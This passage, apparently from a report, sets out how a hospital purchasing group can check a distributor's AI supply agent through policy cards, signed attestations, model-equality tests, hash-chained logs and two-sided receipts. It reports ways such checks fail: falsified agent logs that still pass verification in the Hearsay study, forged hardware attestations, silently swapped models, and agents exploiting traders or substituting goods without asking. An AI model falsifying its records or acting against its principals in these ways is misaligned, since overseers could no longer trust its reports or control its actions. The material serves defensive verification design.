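The third row is easy to overlook. "Require escalation" doesn't necessarily mean that the agent will ask the buyer, though a buyer may read it that way. In Mavračić's banking example, the question goes to a supervisor at the bank. A supply agent could likewise follow its card by asking its own manager, who approves the substitute and sends the lorry. Each trigger on Mnemom's sample card has a condition, an action and a reason, but no field for who receives the question or whether the agent waits for an answer. The group will need both facts to compare the two agents' escalation policies.

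The distributor should answer in sentences of the form "if X happens, the agent does Y before Z". A good answer for the first row would be "If the ordered code is out of stock, the agent messages the hospital's equipment desk and does not load a different code until it receives approval." Someone at the loading bay could tell whether the agent had done this.

Next the group should look for what the card leaves out, which takes more effort because nothing on the page marks the gaps. The printed rules in Mavračić's examples are useful for practising this. In the banking card, one rule allows payments of up to £2,000 to existing payees, and another escalates payments to new payees from £1,000. No rule covers a £500 payment to a new payee that passes every check, or a low-risk £5,000 payment to an existing payee.

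The paper's second example is a card for an agent that sorts patients by urgency. It allows a recommendation when the risk level is below 0.6 and escalates when there is a red flag, low confidence or missing vital signs. Neither rule covers a patient with a risk level of 0.8, full vital signs, high confidence and no red flag. If a 70-year-old has chest pain that counts as a red flag but a risk level below 0.6, both rules apply. Mavračić presents these as selected rules, so a full card may deal with such cases. But the main automatic checks the paper describes test formats, dates and cross-references, not whether the rules cover every case or contradict each other, so a card with either problem can pass validation.

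The hospital group should therefore ask what the supply agent does when no rule applies and when two rules conflict. If the default is to ship, the card permits anything its writers didn't foresee, including the new connector under the old code. If the default is to stop and ask, gaps in the card cause delays rather than wasted tubing.

A reader can also look for tolerances. The banking card sets a target of 1 per cent for the share of payment attempts that violate its own policy. That target may be sensible, but a reader who saw only the list of denied actions would not guess it. A distributor could sincerely declare that its agent never substitutes without asking, even though its managers accept that one shipment in a hundred will break the rule.

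### Checking the version and the date

A card that was accurate when written may no longer describe the agent, so the group should record which version it read and when, how long that version is valid, and whether the supply agent now runs under a later one. Policy Cards help because each has a version number and a creation date, and can include a validity period. Mavračić intends any change to a card to produce a new version that needs fresh approval. An auditor can then compare two versions line by line.

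Version numbers can be confusing, even in the Alignment Card's own software. Pkg Stats' *@mnemom/agent-alignment-protocol*, a page about the JavaScript package, lists it at version 0.6.2. The README bundled with that package gives the current version as 0.1.1 and calls it a draft, while the sample card in the same README gives 0.5.0. The three numbers may well count different things, such as the software, the document and the card format. A purchasing agent that looked for "the version" could pick any of them. The number on the sample card identifies the protocol, so two cards with different rules could have the same number.

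A card can also stay the same while the agent changes. A commentary published by O'Reilly describes an agent whose refund decisions change when its operator replaces GPT-4 with GPT-4.5, although its Agent Card still lists the same capabilities. The commentary calls the resulting failures "ghost breaks" because monitoring tools detect no change in the interface. It offers no measurements, but the contrast between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in Wang and colleagues' simulated market lends it some support. The versioning rule for Policy Cards does not cover this case, because replacing the model does not change the card's text.

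The O'Reilly commentary proposes that any change of model require a new card version and a fresh review by the other side. The hospital group would then have to put its list of situations to the distributor again and reconsider how much the agent's past conduct still counts. The distributor may update its model every few weeks, and a full review each time would cost more than the joint reorder saves. A workable compromise is to require notice of every change but repeat only the questions about substitution. The group would still have to trust the distributor to give notice, because a signature on the card would not show which model is running.

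### What a declaration is good for

One reason to still ask for a declaration is that the distributor may never have decided what its agent should do. Mavračić observes that organisations scatter their obligations across contracts, risk registers and process documents, so the people who configure an agent may not know what the sales team promised. Asking directly about changed connectors can make the distributor decide while it is still easy to do so.

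A specific declaration also gives both sides something to test. Mavračić suggests feeding an agent invented events in a test environment that reads the same card as the live system, and checking that each rule has the right effect. The hospital group could ask the distributor to simulate ten shortages, including one with a new connector under an old code, and report what the agent did. Because the distributor would be testing itself, the results would be weak evidence of good faith, but they could still reveal an honest mistake.

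The strongest reason is that a declaration makes a later breach identifiable. Suppose another maker's set arrives and the distributor has declared nothing. The distributor can reply that shipping a listed equivalent is normal in the trade, and the two organisations will argue about what anyone was entitled to expect. If the distributor had declared that its agent would not load a different product code without the group's approval, the delivery note and the absence of an approval would be enough to establish a breach. The group would also learn something about the agent's type, or at least about how well the distributor controls it.

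A declaration can also support a legal claim. In general, a promise written into a contract is enforceable as a term of it, and a false statement of fact that persuades someone to sign can be a misrepresentation, though the details vary between legal systems. Courts tend to give little weight to vague praise, so turning value words into predicted actions also helps with legal claims. "Our agent will not load a different product code without written approval" is a much better basis for a claim than "our agent values transparency."

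The hospital group should ask what happens after a breach before it relies on the card. On Mavračić's banking card, the most serious violations, such as a transfer to a sanctioned party, trigger an immediate review inside the bank. A similar entry on the distributor's card would start a review at the distributor, and the group might never hear of it. The group needs the distributor to be required to report breaches to it and to face a financial penalty for them.

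Such a consequence also makes the original statement more credible, because making it falsely now risks a penalty. Suppose an opportunist expects to make $6,000 a quarter from silent substitutions and would lose $20,000 if caught breaking the declaration. If the group would detect the breach 40 per cent of the time, the expected cost is $8,000, and the opportunist does better to keep the promise or refuse to make it. At a detection rate of 20 per cent, the expected cost falls to $4,000 and the false promise becomes profitable. The declaration's credibility therefore depends on how well the group can find out what the supply agent did.

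## Checking attestations of identity, authority and software

Publishing a false declaration takes almost no effort, but a false attestation is harder to produce because it needs a valid digital signature. The signer uses a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed that exact text. The hospital group can ask for attestations on four questions, each covering a narrow fact.

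| Question | Who signs | What the signature ties together | How it ends | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the agent? | An issuer of certificates | The distributor's name and a public key | Expiry or a revocation list | What the agent will do |
| Whose authority does it carry? | A person at the distributor | That person, the agent and a set of limits | Expiry or a status check | Whether that person could grant the authority, and how the agent will use it |
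| What software does it run? | A key inside the server's processor | A fingerprint of the code and the key for the connection | The chip maker withdraws the key, or the group stops accepting that version | What the code will do in a new case, and which remote model answers it |
| What did an assessor find? | The assessor | A version of the agent and a set of results | A new version, or withdrawal by the assessor | Cases outside the assessment |

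### Who operates the agent

An issuer the group already trusts verifies the distributor's identity, then signs a certificate containing the distributor's name and the supply agent's public key. When the supply agent connects, the purchasing agent sends it a fresh random number to sign. An impostor that has copied only the certificate cannot sign the number, because it lacks the supply agent's private key.

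King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, require this proof and recommend credentials that last hours or days. A stolen key for a 24-hour certificate becomes useless within a day, even if the group never checks the revocation list.

An agent's own statement of its identity is much weaker evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* describes a dispute in which Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a line of text in their web requests, and Muse sent none. Any program can add or omit such a line, so including it would not prove an agent's identity.

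Certificates identify an agent's operator better than they identify the particular agent. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, points out that OAuth, the usual standard for giving software access to an account, identifies a registered application and not the agent making decisions inside it. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, is also concerned that an agent's abilities can change while its authorisation stays the same. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* calls this "identity drift". For example, the supply agent's certificate could remain valid after the distributor gives the agent a new model and permission to choose substitutes. The group would still know whom to call or sue, but not whether the agent asks before making a substitution.

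### Whose authority it carries

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed design for proving authority. It extends existing web login standards with three signed files, called tokens. In the hospital example, the distributor's sales director logs in through an identity provider, which signs an ID token stating who the director is. The director registers the supply agent with the provider, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. The director then signs a delegation token, which permits the agent to act within stated limits until a stated time.

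The delegation token refers to the other two, for example by including a hash of each, which is a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if the data change. If someone attached the director's permission to a different agent, the hashes would not match. The purchasing agent checks the signatures, the hashes and the expiry date, and looks for a revocation at the address where the distributor posts them. It then compares the deal with the token's limits, so an $80,000 order fails if the token allows commitments of up to $60,000 an order.

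The chain is valid only if the director has the right to bind the company. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports a World Bank specialist's November 2026 ratings of the systems governments could use to check agents. She rated authentication of the approving person as strong, proof that someone may represent a company as weak, and confirmation that a specific action falls within an agent's authority as "to be built". A private buyer may know its supplier better than a government office knows an applicant, but it still has to establish whether the director can bind the company.

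Limits on totals are also hard to check when copies of an agent act at the same time. Suppose the distributor allows commitments of $100,000 a day, and two copies of its agent each accept a $60,000 order at the same moment. If the copies check their orders separately, both pass, even though they total $120,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that looks up the agent's current authority at every transaction and reserves part of the limit before issuing a single-use credential, so the second order would fail.

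The words that define the agent's task can also be vague. South and colleagues argue that software can reliably enforce rules about files and systems, but that open-ended tasks are harder to write as rules. A permission to "fill customer orders" does not specify whether sending another maker's infusion set counts as filling an order.

Even a perfect token shows only what an agent is authorized to do. An agent may be authorized to ship a listed equivalent without asking, so an opportunist can pass this check as easily as an agent that asks first. South and colleagues claim too much when they write that mutual authentication lets agents trust each other's intentions. In their example, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent process a claim. Authentication stops an outsider from posing as the hospital, but it would not stop a genuine insurer's agent from rejecting valid claims to save money.

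The hospital group can protect itself better with a signature of its own. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a buyer signs a payment approval linked by a hash to the contents of the transaction. If the group approved payment for one product code, a delivery with a different code would not match the approval, and the distributor could not claim that the group had agreed to pay for it. The approval would not prevent the wrong tubing from being delivered on a day when the wards need the right tubing.

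### What software it runs

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program's memory, so even the server's owner should be unable to read or change it. Remote attestation is a four-step process that lets someone elsewhere check what is running there.

1. **Measurement.** As the supply agent's software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it. If the distributor's instructions to the agent load with the software, the hash covers them too, and changing one word produces a different hash.
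2. **Signed report.** The purchasing agent sends a fresh random number. The processor returns a report that contains the hash, the number and the version of its own firmware, signed with a key that the chip maker has certified. The random number stops the distributor from replaying an old report.
3. **Comparison.** The group compares the hash with a reference value, which is the hash of a version it has agreed to deal with. It also checks whether the chip maker has withdrawn the key or issued a security fix that the server lacks.
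4. **Binding to the session.** The software creates a new key for the connection inside the protected area, and the report includes a hash of the public half. The purchasing agent confirms that the connection uses that key. Without this step, the distributor could obtain a genuine report from an approved copy and hold the conversation from a different program.

The reference value should come from someone other than the distributor. If the distributor supplies it, a match shows only that the server runs the program the distributor chose. The group learns more if it can itself build the program from source code and compute the hash, or if an assessor has read the code and vouches for the hash.

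An owner with physical access may also defeat the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment that costs less than $1,000. In some cases they extracted report-signing keys from fully updated machines, which would let an attacker forge a report. A distributor that keeps the supply agent on its own servers has this access. If a cloud company hosts the agent, the distributor would need that company's help or a way into its building.

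### Which model answers

Many agents rely on a model that runs on another company's computers. The supply agent's software, for example, may send text over the internet to a model company and act on the reply. The processor can measure that software, including the setting that names the model and the address that receives the request, but it cannot measure the model itself. The report can therefore show that the agent requested a particular model, but not that the company ran it. To prove that, the company would have to attest its own servers and tie each reply to that attestation. Alternatively, a distributor could use its own protected hardware to run an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that define it.

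Statistical tests offer partial evidence of which model a service is running. A tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether the answers differ by more than chance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2025) to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them did not match those produced by Meta's published weights. A mismatch need not mean fraud, because a service may compress a model to run it more cheaply.

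Resellers can also swap one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three services that claimed to pass requests to well-known companies' models. About 46 per cent of its fingerprint tests failed to confirm the advertised model.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text struggle to detect when a provider uses a compressed version of the model or swaps models on only some requests. If the provider swaps the model on one request in ten, for example, the average difference between its answers and the genuine model's is a tenth of what it would be if every request were swapped, and a typical test needs roughly a hundred times as many samples to detect it.

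Tests work better when the service returns the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detected changes as small as one step of further training by requesting one word or word fragment at a time. This method could reveal a model update the distributor did not announce, but many services withhold these probabilities.

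The hospital group cannot run most of these tests itself because it sees only the supply agent's messages, which depend on the distributor's instructions and software as well as on the model. The distributor or an assessor would have to test the model service and share the results.

### What a zero-knowledge proof could add

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data it used. A model company could publish a fingerprint of its model's weights and attach a proof to each reply showing that the reply came from weights with that fingerprint. The weights would stay secret, and the group would not have to trust a chip.

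These proofs are still slow to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which a modern graphics processor can run in about a second or less without the proof. *zkGPT* (2025) took less than 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Newer systems may be faster, but at these speeds a distributor could not practically prove every reply from the much larger models that run commercial agents.

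Such proofs are better suited to small computations. The distributor could prove that every line on a delivery note either has the product code that was ordered or carries the group's signed approval, without revealing the rest of its shipping data. The proof would not show that the delivery note matches what is on the pallet.

### What an outside assessor found

An assessor can examine things that the distributor will not show a customer, such as the agent's instructions or its conduct in a simulated shortage. The assessor's signed statement should name the hash of the version it examined, the date and the cases it tried. Otherwise the distributor can show last year's results for an agent it has since replaced.

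The group should check what kind of assessment it has received. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, means that an organisation has processes for overseeing its AI systems, but it does not cover what an individual agent does when infusion sets run short.

The assessor's incentives matter too. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and some of their readings were rechecked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. An agent's behaviour is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, so assessors of AI agents may be more tempted to report falsely.

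A pass is stronger evidence when fewer opportunists also pass. If an assessor passes every agent that asks first and 40 per cent of opportunists, a pass raises the group's probability that an agent asks first from 0.7 to about 0.85, which is enough to coordinate. If a more lenient assessor passes 70 per cent of opportunists, a pass raises it only to about 0.77, and the group should still decline.

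### Why knowing the software does not settle the behaviour

Even if the group could verify everything, including the exact model and the full instructions, it could not tell what the supply agent would do when a connector changes but keeps its old catalogue number.

The group could often predict what ordinary software would do by reading its code. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably predict its choices from them. People can read the model's instructions, but these may have the same gaps as a declared policy, and the model has to interpret them.

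The other way to find out is to run the agent on the case. The group must first think of the case, then reproduce what the agent would see on the day, such as the stock figures, a manager's message about late orders and the wording of the purchasing agent's reply. Operators often let a model choose among likely words partly at random, so even an identical case can end differently.

For example, Wang and colleagues knew which models they were using in their simulated market and had written the instruction to exploit other traders. They still had to run the market to learn that this instruction would change GPT-5.4's conduct far more than GPT-5.5's.

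The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, has set up a group on trust in AI agents that treats identity and behaviour as separate questions. One co-chair, quoted in IT-Online's *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (2026), distinguishes between who is acting and how that actor can be expected to behave.

Attestation still makes other evidence more useful. If an assessor tested the version with a certain hash and the agent's attestation reports the same hash, the group can apply the test results to the agent it is dealing with, subject to the usual limits of behavioural tests. If the hash has changed, the results may no longer apply.

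The group will learn most by asking for attestation of something simple. The distributor could put a short conventional program between the supply agent and the warehouse system to block the release of a different product code without the group's signed approval. An assessor can read such a program in an afternoon and predict what it will do. Code this simple could even support commitments that depend on another agent's code, whereas a language model is too complex for either side to analyse like this. The program would not detect a new connector supplied under an old code, but it would stop the substitution that worries the group most, regardless of the model's preferences.

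### Where the standards stand

The distributor and the group cannot yet adopt a single finished standard for all of this. South and colleagues' design is a research proposal that builds on established standards.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, began its work on this subject with a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The draft asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how operators should revoke its keys. It focuses on agents inside an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial work. The distributor's agent is external, though its contract gives some reason to trust its source.

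In October 2026, NIST followed this with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for a record the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it plans a practice guide with worked examples.

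The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is also at an early stage. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the subject recurred at its November meeting, in two working groups and in a separate session on delegation and traceability. The documents by King and colleagues and by Sharif are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which carry no IETF endorsement. A supplier that advertises compliance with an "IETF draft" may therefore be following one person's proposal. The version by King and colleagues was set to expire on 16 September 2026.

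Adoption of cryptographic identity checks appears low, although the evidence is thin. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that give agents access to tools and found that 99.4 per cent had none. He works for a security company and ran the survey himself, and his findings about tool servers may not apply to trading agents.

### When silence is bad news

The distributor may decline to provide any attestation. Two papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain when a buyer should hold silence against a seller. Applied to the distributor, the argument has five premises:

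1. The distributor knows its agent's quality.
2. It can prove that quality and cannot prove a false one.
3. Proof costs almost nothing and gives away no other secrets.
4. The group knows that the distributor could provide proof.
5. The group reasons about why a distributor would stay silent.

Suppose agents are of high, medium or low quality, depending on how reliably they ask before substituting, and that the three levels are equally common. The group will pay a quarterly fee equal to what it thinks the joint reorder is worth, which is $12,000 with a high-quality agent, $6,000 with a medium one and $3,000 with a low one. If every distributor stayed silent, the group would pay the average, $7,000.

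A distributor with a high-quality agent would then provide proof and collect $12,000. The group would know that the silent distributors had medium- or low-quality agents and would offer them $4,500 each. Those with medium-quality agents would then prove their quality to collect $6,000. Only distributors with low-quality agents would stay silent, and the group would pay them $3,000 each. Economists call this unravelling, because each disclosure makes the distributors who stay silent look worse.

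The cost of proof can stop the process. If proof costs $4,000, a distributor with a high-quality agent still gains by providing it, because the distributor keeps $8,000. A distributor with a medium-quality agent would keep only $2,000, which is less than the $3,000 it would get even if the group assumed its agent was low quality. It therefore stays silent, and silent distributors get $4,500. If proof costs $8,000, nobody provides it and the group learns nothing from silence. A fresh assessment after every model update could easily be this expensive.

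Trade secrets have a similar effect. The supply agent's instructions may contain rival hospitals' prices, so a distributor with an excellent agent may have to refuse an inspection. Suppose proof is free, but confidentiality prevents a quarter of distributors at each quality level from providing it. The silent distributors then include all those with low-quality agents and a quarter of the others, and their average value is $5,000. It would therefore be wrong to treat every silent distributor as the worst kind.

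The most serious problem for AI agents is that there is no accepted test for the quality the group cares about. A distributor can prove its name, its agent's authority and perhaps its code, but not that the agent will ask in a case nobody has foreseen. Because of the specification-execution gap, the distributor may not know whether it will. Since nobody can prove this, a distributor's silence about it is not evidence against its agent.

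The buyer may also fail to draw the inference. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who received no disclosure were not sceptical enough about the reason. The agents in the Salesforce-led study often failed to ask for missing documents, so the group should give its purchasing agent a list of expected attestations and a rule for what to do when one is missing.

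The group can learn more from silence by asking for less. Attesting only the short program that controls product codes would reveal no prices and would not need repeating when the distributor changed its model. A distributor whose agent asks first would have little reason to refuse, so an unexplained refusal should lower the group's estimate below 0.7.

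## Building a record both sides can rely on

A penalty for breaking a declaration works only if the hospital group can find out what the supply agent did. Most of the evidence is in the distributor's logs, which the distributor writes, stores and could change. Before the first joint reorder, the two organisations should agree on what those logs will contain and how an outsider could check them.

### What a record must contain

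An entry that reads "shipped 400 sets, code B" doesn't show what the agent was trying to achieve. The group needs six facts about the decision to begin working that out. AP-Trace, the log format that Mnemom publishes alongside its Alignment Card, covers some of them.

| Fact | Why it matters in a shortage | AP-Trace's sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Options available | Shipping without asking means less if the agent had no way to ask | The options the agent considered, with scores and warning flags |
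| Information held at the time | The agent may or may not have seen that code B doesn't fit the group's pumps | No field |
| Instruction in force | A manager may have told the agent to clear all late orders that day | A reference to the agent's card |
| Action | The group needs to know what the agent sent and when | The action's type, name and category, and the time |
| Outcome | The wards may have used the sets or sent them back | No field |
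| Whether the agent asked a human | Asking is what the distributor promised | Whether the agent considered escalating, whether it had to, and why |

In the sample entry, a shopping agent scores two products at 0.85 and 0.72. It recommends the first and notes that the second was sponsored. It also records that it didn't need to escalate, because it was recommending a product, not buying one.

If "ask the buyer" is missing from the list of options the agent considered, a reader can't tell whether the agent was unable to ask or never thought of it. The distributor should therefore have its ordinary software record which actions were open to the agent at that moment.

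Mnemom describes AP-Trace as "sampled, not complete", because it captures decision points but may miss significant reasoning between them. In one README example, a developer marks the function whose decisions the software should log, so a substitution made by an unmarked function might leave no entry. Mnemom also provides a tool that compares entries with the agent's card, for example to check that the agent escalated when the card required it. A pass means only that the entries are consistent with the card. Mnemom acknowledges that an agent can produce perfect traces while acting against its principal's interests, and the reasons it logs may not be its real ones.

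A log can also contain every message and still leave responsibility unclear. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, argue that an auditor must also see what work remains, who is responsible for it and what evidence justified each change. In a shortage, the record would show that the equipment nurse still had to give the group's approval. Their method assumes fully cooperative agents, so it would help more with honest confusion than with an opportunist.

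### A hash chain with three entries

Even if the distributor agrees to log all six facts, the group still needs to know that nobody edited the log after the wrong tubing arrived. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The hashes below are invented and have four characters, but real ones usually have 64.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
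|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Order received: 400 sets, code A | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:20 Code A out of stock, code B chosen, buyer not asked | 7c1e | b94d |
| 3 | 09:45 Loaded 400 sets, code B | b94d | 2f60 |

The hash in the last column covers both the entry's text and the previous hash. Suppose someone at the distributor tries to alter the record.

1. The person changes entry 2 to "buyer approved code B". Its hash becomes e35a.
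2. Entry 3 still contains b94d, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch.
3. To hide the mismatch, the person puts e35a into entry 3, and the hash of entry 3 becomes 91d7. The chain is now consistent again.
4. The group received the last hash, 2f60, at 09:45. The distributor's chain now ends in 91d7, so the group can tell that someone has changed the log.

Without that outside copy of the last hash, the distributor could rewrite the whole chain, or delete entry 3 and present the first two as the complete log. If the distributor signs each hash it sends, the group can also show a court that it didn't invent the hash.

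The chain still works if old records become unreadable. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed authorisation system for agents, erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the entries and their hashes. The distributor could do the same with customer data it no longer needs.

### Logs held by a third party

A transparency log is an append-only list that a third party keeps and others can check. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for sealing the records of agent runs, traces the idea from Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents to Certificate Transparency, which logs website certificates across the internet.

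The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, called the root, covers every entry. To prove that a particular entry is in a log of a million, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root. Independent witnesses sign each root, which makes it harder for the operator to show the distributor one history and the group another.

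The operator must be independent of the distributor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes anchoring agents' records to a blockchain, points out that outsiders must still trust an organisation that controls its own append-only log.

An outside log also provides better evidence of when an entry was written. A distributor can put any time in its own entry, but it cannot change when the third party received the hash. The time of receipt shows that the entry existed by then, though not when the event happened.

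### Unaltered, true and complete

The group wants to know that nobody has altered the entries, that each was true when the agent wrote it, and that none is missing. Hash chains and transparency logs protect only against alteration. If the supply agent falsely writes "buyer approved code B" at 09:20, the chain preserves the false statement. If the agent never records the substitution, the chain shows no gap.

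Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent called aider. They added a hash chain to its log and then made the software falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can also lose entries without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The logs from 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 were missing tool calls the model had made.

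Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked readers which records had been altered. One model flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered records but also 42 per cent of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals.

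A second record worked much better. The researchers kept their own log of the traffic between the agent's software and the model, and compared the two logs in both directions. On one set of runs, all coding tasks, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. If the distributor controlled the second log instead of the researchers, the group would again have to trust the distributor. The company that supplies the model might provide an independent copy, since its stored calls matched the researchers' log exactly.

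Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. In the hospital case, the signed logs for March would be identical whether the supply agent asked before every substitution or made one extra substitution without asking and left it out of its log. Nobody who reads only those logs can know which happened.

### Receipts signed by both agents

The purchasing agent can be the second writer. In a two-sided receipt, both agents sign the same short record of an exchange and each keeps a copy.

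This helps with truth because the supply agent now needs an approval signed by the purchasing agent to establish that "the buyer approved code B". An entry in its own log is no longer enough. The receipt must also identify exactly what the group approved. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of records shared between buyers' and suppliers' agents, requires each acceptance to refer to the exact version of the offer it answers. Otherwise, the distributor could attach the group's approval of one substitute to a later offer of a different one.

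Receipts also help with missing entries. If the agents number the receipts and the distributor produces numbers 11 and 13, the group can produce number 12.

The receiver of a message has to sign for it explicitly. In *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) point out that a message in a log doesn't show that anyone received it. They propose bundling each message with its signatures, log proofs and evidence of authority, so that a reviewer can check it later without access to either organisation's live systems. Their prototype rejected all 17 faulty cases in one test on invented healthcare workflows. However, the same administration controlled both the log's key and the witness's key, so the test did not show what an independent witness would add.

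*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a transparency log. On a laptop, creating each receipt took only about 0.45 milliseconds, excluding the time needed to reach a public log, and each receipt occupied 467 bytes. Figuera reports that no service had adopted the protocol, because services have little reason to issue receipts. The hospital group can give the distributor a reason by making receipts a condition of the contract.

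Receipts still cover only the messages the agents exchange. Both agents can honestly sign a record that the supply agent reported an empty warehouse, even if the warehouse is full. If the supply agent substitutes without sending a message, there is nothing to sign. An agent can also take the other's signature and withhold its own. The contract can reduce the last two problems by treating any substitution without a receipt as unapproved.

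### Checking a promise against several records

The group's own staff also scan every pallet at the loading bay, which gives the group a record that the supply agent doesn't write. Zhao and colleagues describe how to test a promise against such records. Before reading any records, the two sides agree on the rule and its version, the actions and period it covers, which records are needed and who writes each one, and how the records will determine the result.

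The distributor's promise could become "In March, no delivery to the group contained a different product code without the group's signed approval." One delivery of code B without an approval contradicts this claim if the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim takes more work, because the group has to match every delivery at the loading bay with an order or approval.

Sometimes the records don't show who took an action. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log contains three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from its account. The agent may have sent the fourth, but a person could also have used the account. Whoever reviews the case should return a verdict of "undecidable" and name the record that would have settled the question.

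The distributor needs protection too. The group could delete an approval to avoid paying for code B, so the distributor should keep its own signed copy.

### Joining two organisations' logs

Each log covers only its owner's side of an exchange, and the entries in the two logs may not match. The group may call an order PO-7714 while the distributor calls it SO-20931. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) addresses this by giving each exchange one permanent number, which both organisations use even when an agent resends a message. Both also log the acknowledgement that closes the exchange.

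Differences between clocks can also obscure the order of events. Suppose the distributor's log shows the lorry loaded at 14:03 and the group's log shows the approval sent at 14:01. If the clocks differ by five minutes, the agent may have loaded the lorry before the approval was sent.

A Lamport clock replaces the time with a counter. Each agent adds one to its counter at every event and attaches the number to its messages. An agent that receives a higher number raises its own counter above it. If the group's approval is numbered 8, any loading that followed receipt of the approval must have a higher number, so a loading event numbered 6 cannot have been a response to it. The supply agent could still write a false number, so the counter is more reliable when someone else also records it.

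Confidential data are harder to handle. To explain why the group got code B, the distributor's log may have to include how much of code A it gave to rival hospitals. The group's log may contain patient information.

Selective disclosure lets an organisation commit to a record and reveal only part of it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed system for agents in different organisations, logs a hash of the details sent to a tool, not the details themselves. If the distributor later reveals the product code, the group can confirm that it matches the earlier hash.

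A plain hash is a poor way to hide a fact that has few possible values. If an order is for fewer than 1,000 sets, anyone can hash every possible quantity and see which one matches. The distributor should add a secret random number to each field before hashing it, and hash the fields separately so that it can reveal one without the others. It will probably reveal the fields that favour it, and the group should allow for that when drawing conclusions from them.

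An auditor with access to both full logs can look for what each side left out, but the organisations must pay the auditor and agree on who may see what.

| Remedy | Cost | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided receipts | Little computing, but both sides must change their software and agree on a format | Proof of what each agent sent or approved | Anything the agents did without exchanging messages |
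| Selective disclosure | More complex logging, and staff to answer requests | A check on chosen facts without handing over the rest | Whether those facts were true when logged, and what the hidden fields contain |
| An auditor who sees both logs | Fees, legal agreements and exposure of confidential data | Entries in one log that have no match in the other | Events that neither side logged, and the auditor's independence |

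For tubing, the group can reasonably start with its own loading-bay scans and a receipt for every substitution. It can use the auditor only for disputes and for a few months chosen at random.

### MPAC as a worked design

Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose a protocol for agents with different principals that combines several of these ideas. A piece of software called the coordinator receives the agents' messages, puts changes in order and keeps the shared record. For work between organisations, the authors recommend a mode in which no agent may make a change until the coordinator authorises it. A shortage would proceed as follows:

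1. Both agents join a session and identify themselves.
2. The supply agent announces that it intends to change one line of the order from code A to code B. It can attach the information on which it based the plan, such as the stock count.
3. The coordinator checks for conflicts. If the purchasing agent has announced that it will hold the same line, the coordinator issues a conflict report and each agent states its position. They can refer a dispute to a named arbiter, who may be a person.
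4. If nobody settles the dispute in time, the coordinator freezes that line of the order and rejects further changes to it.
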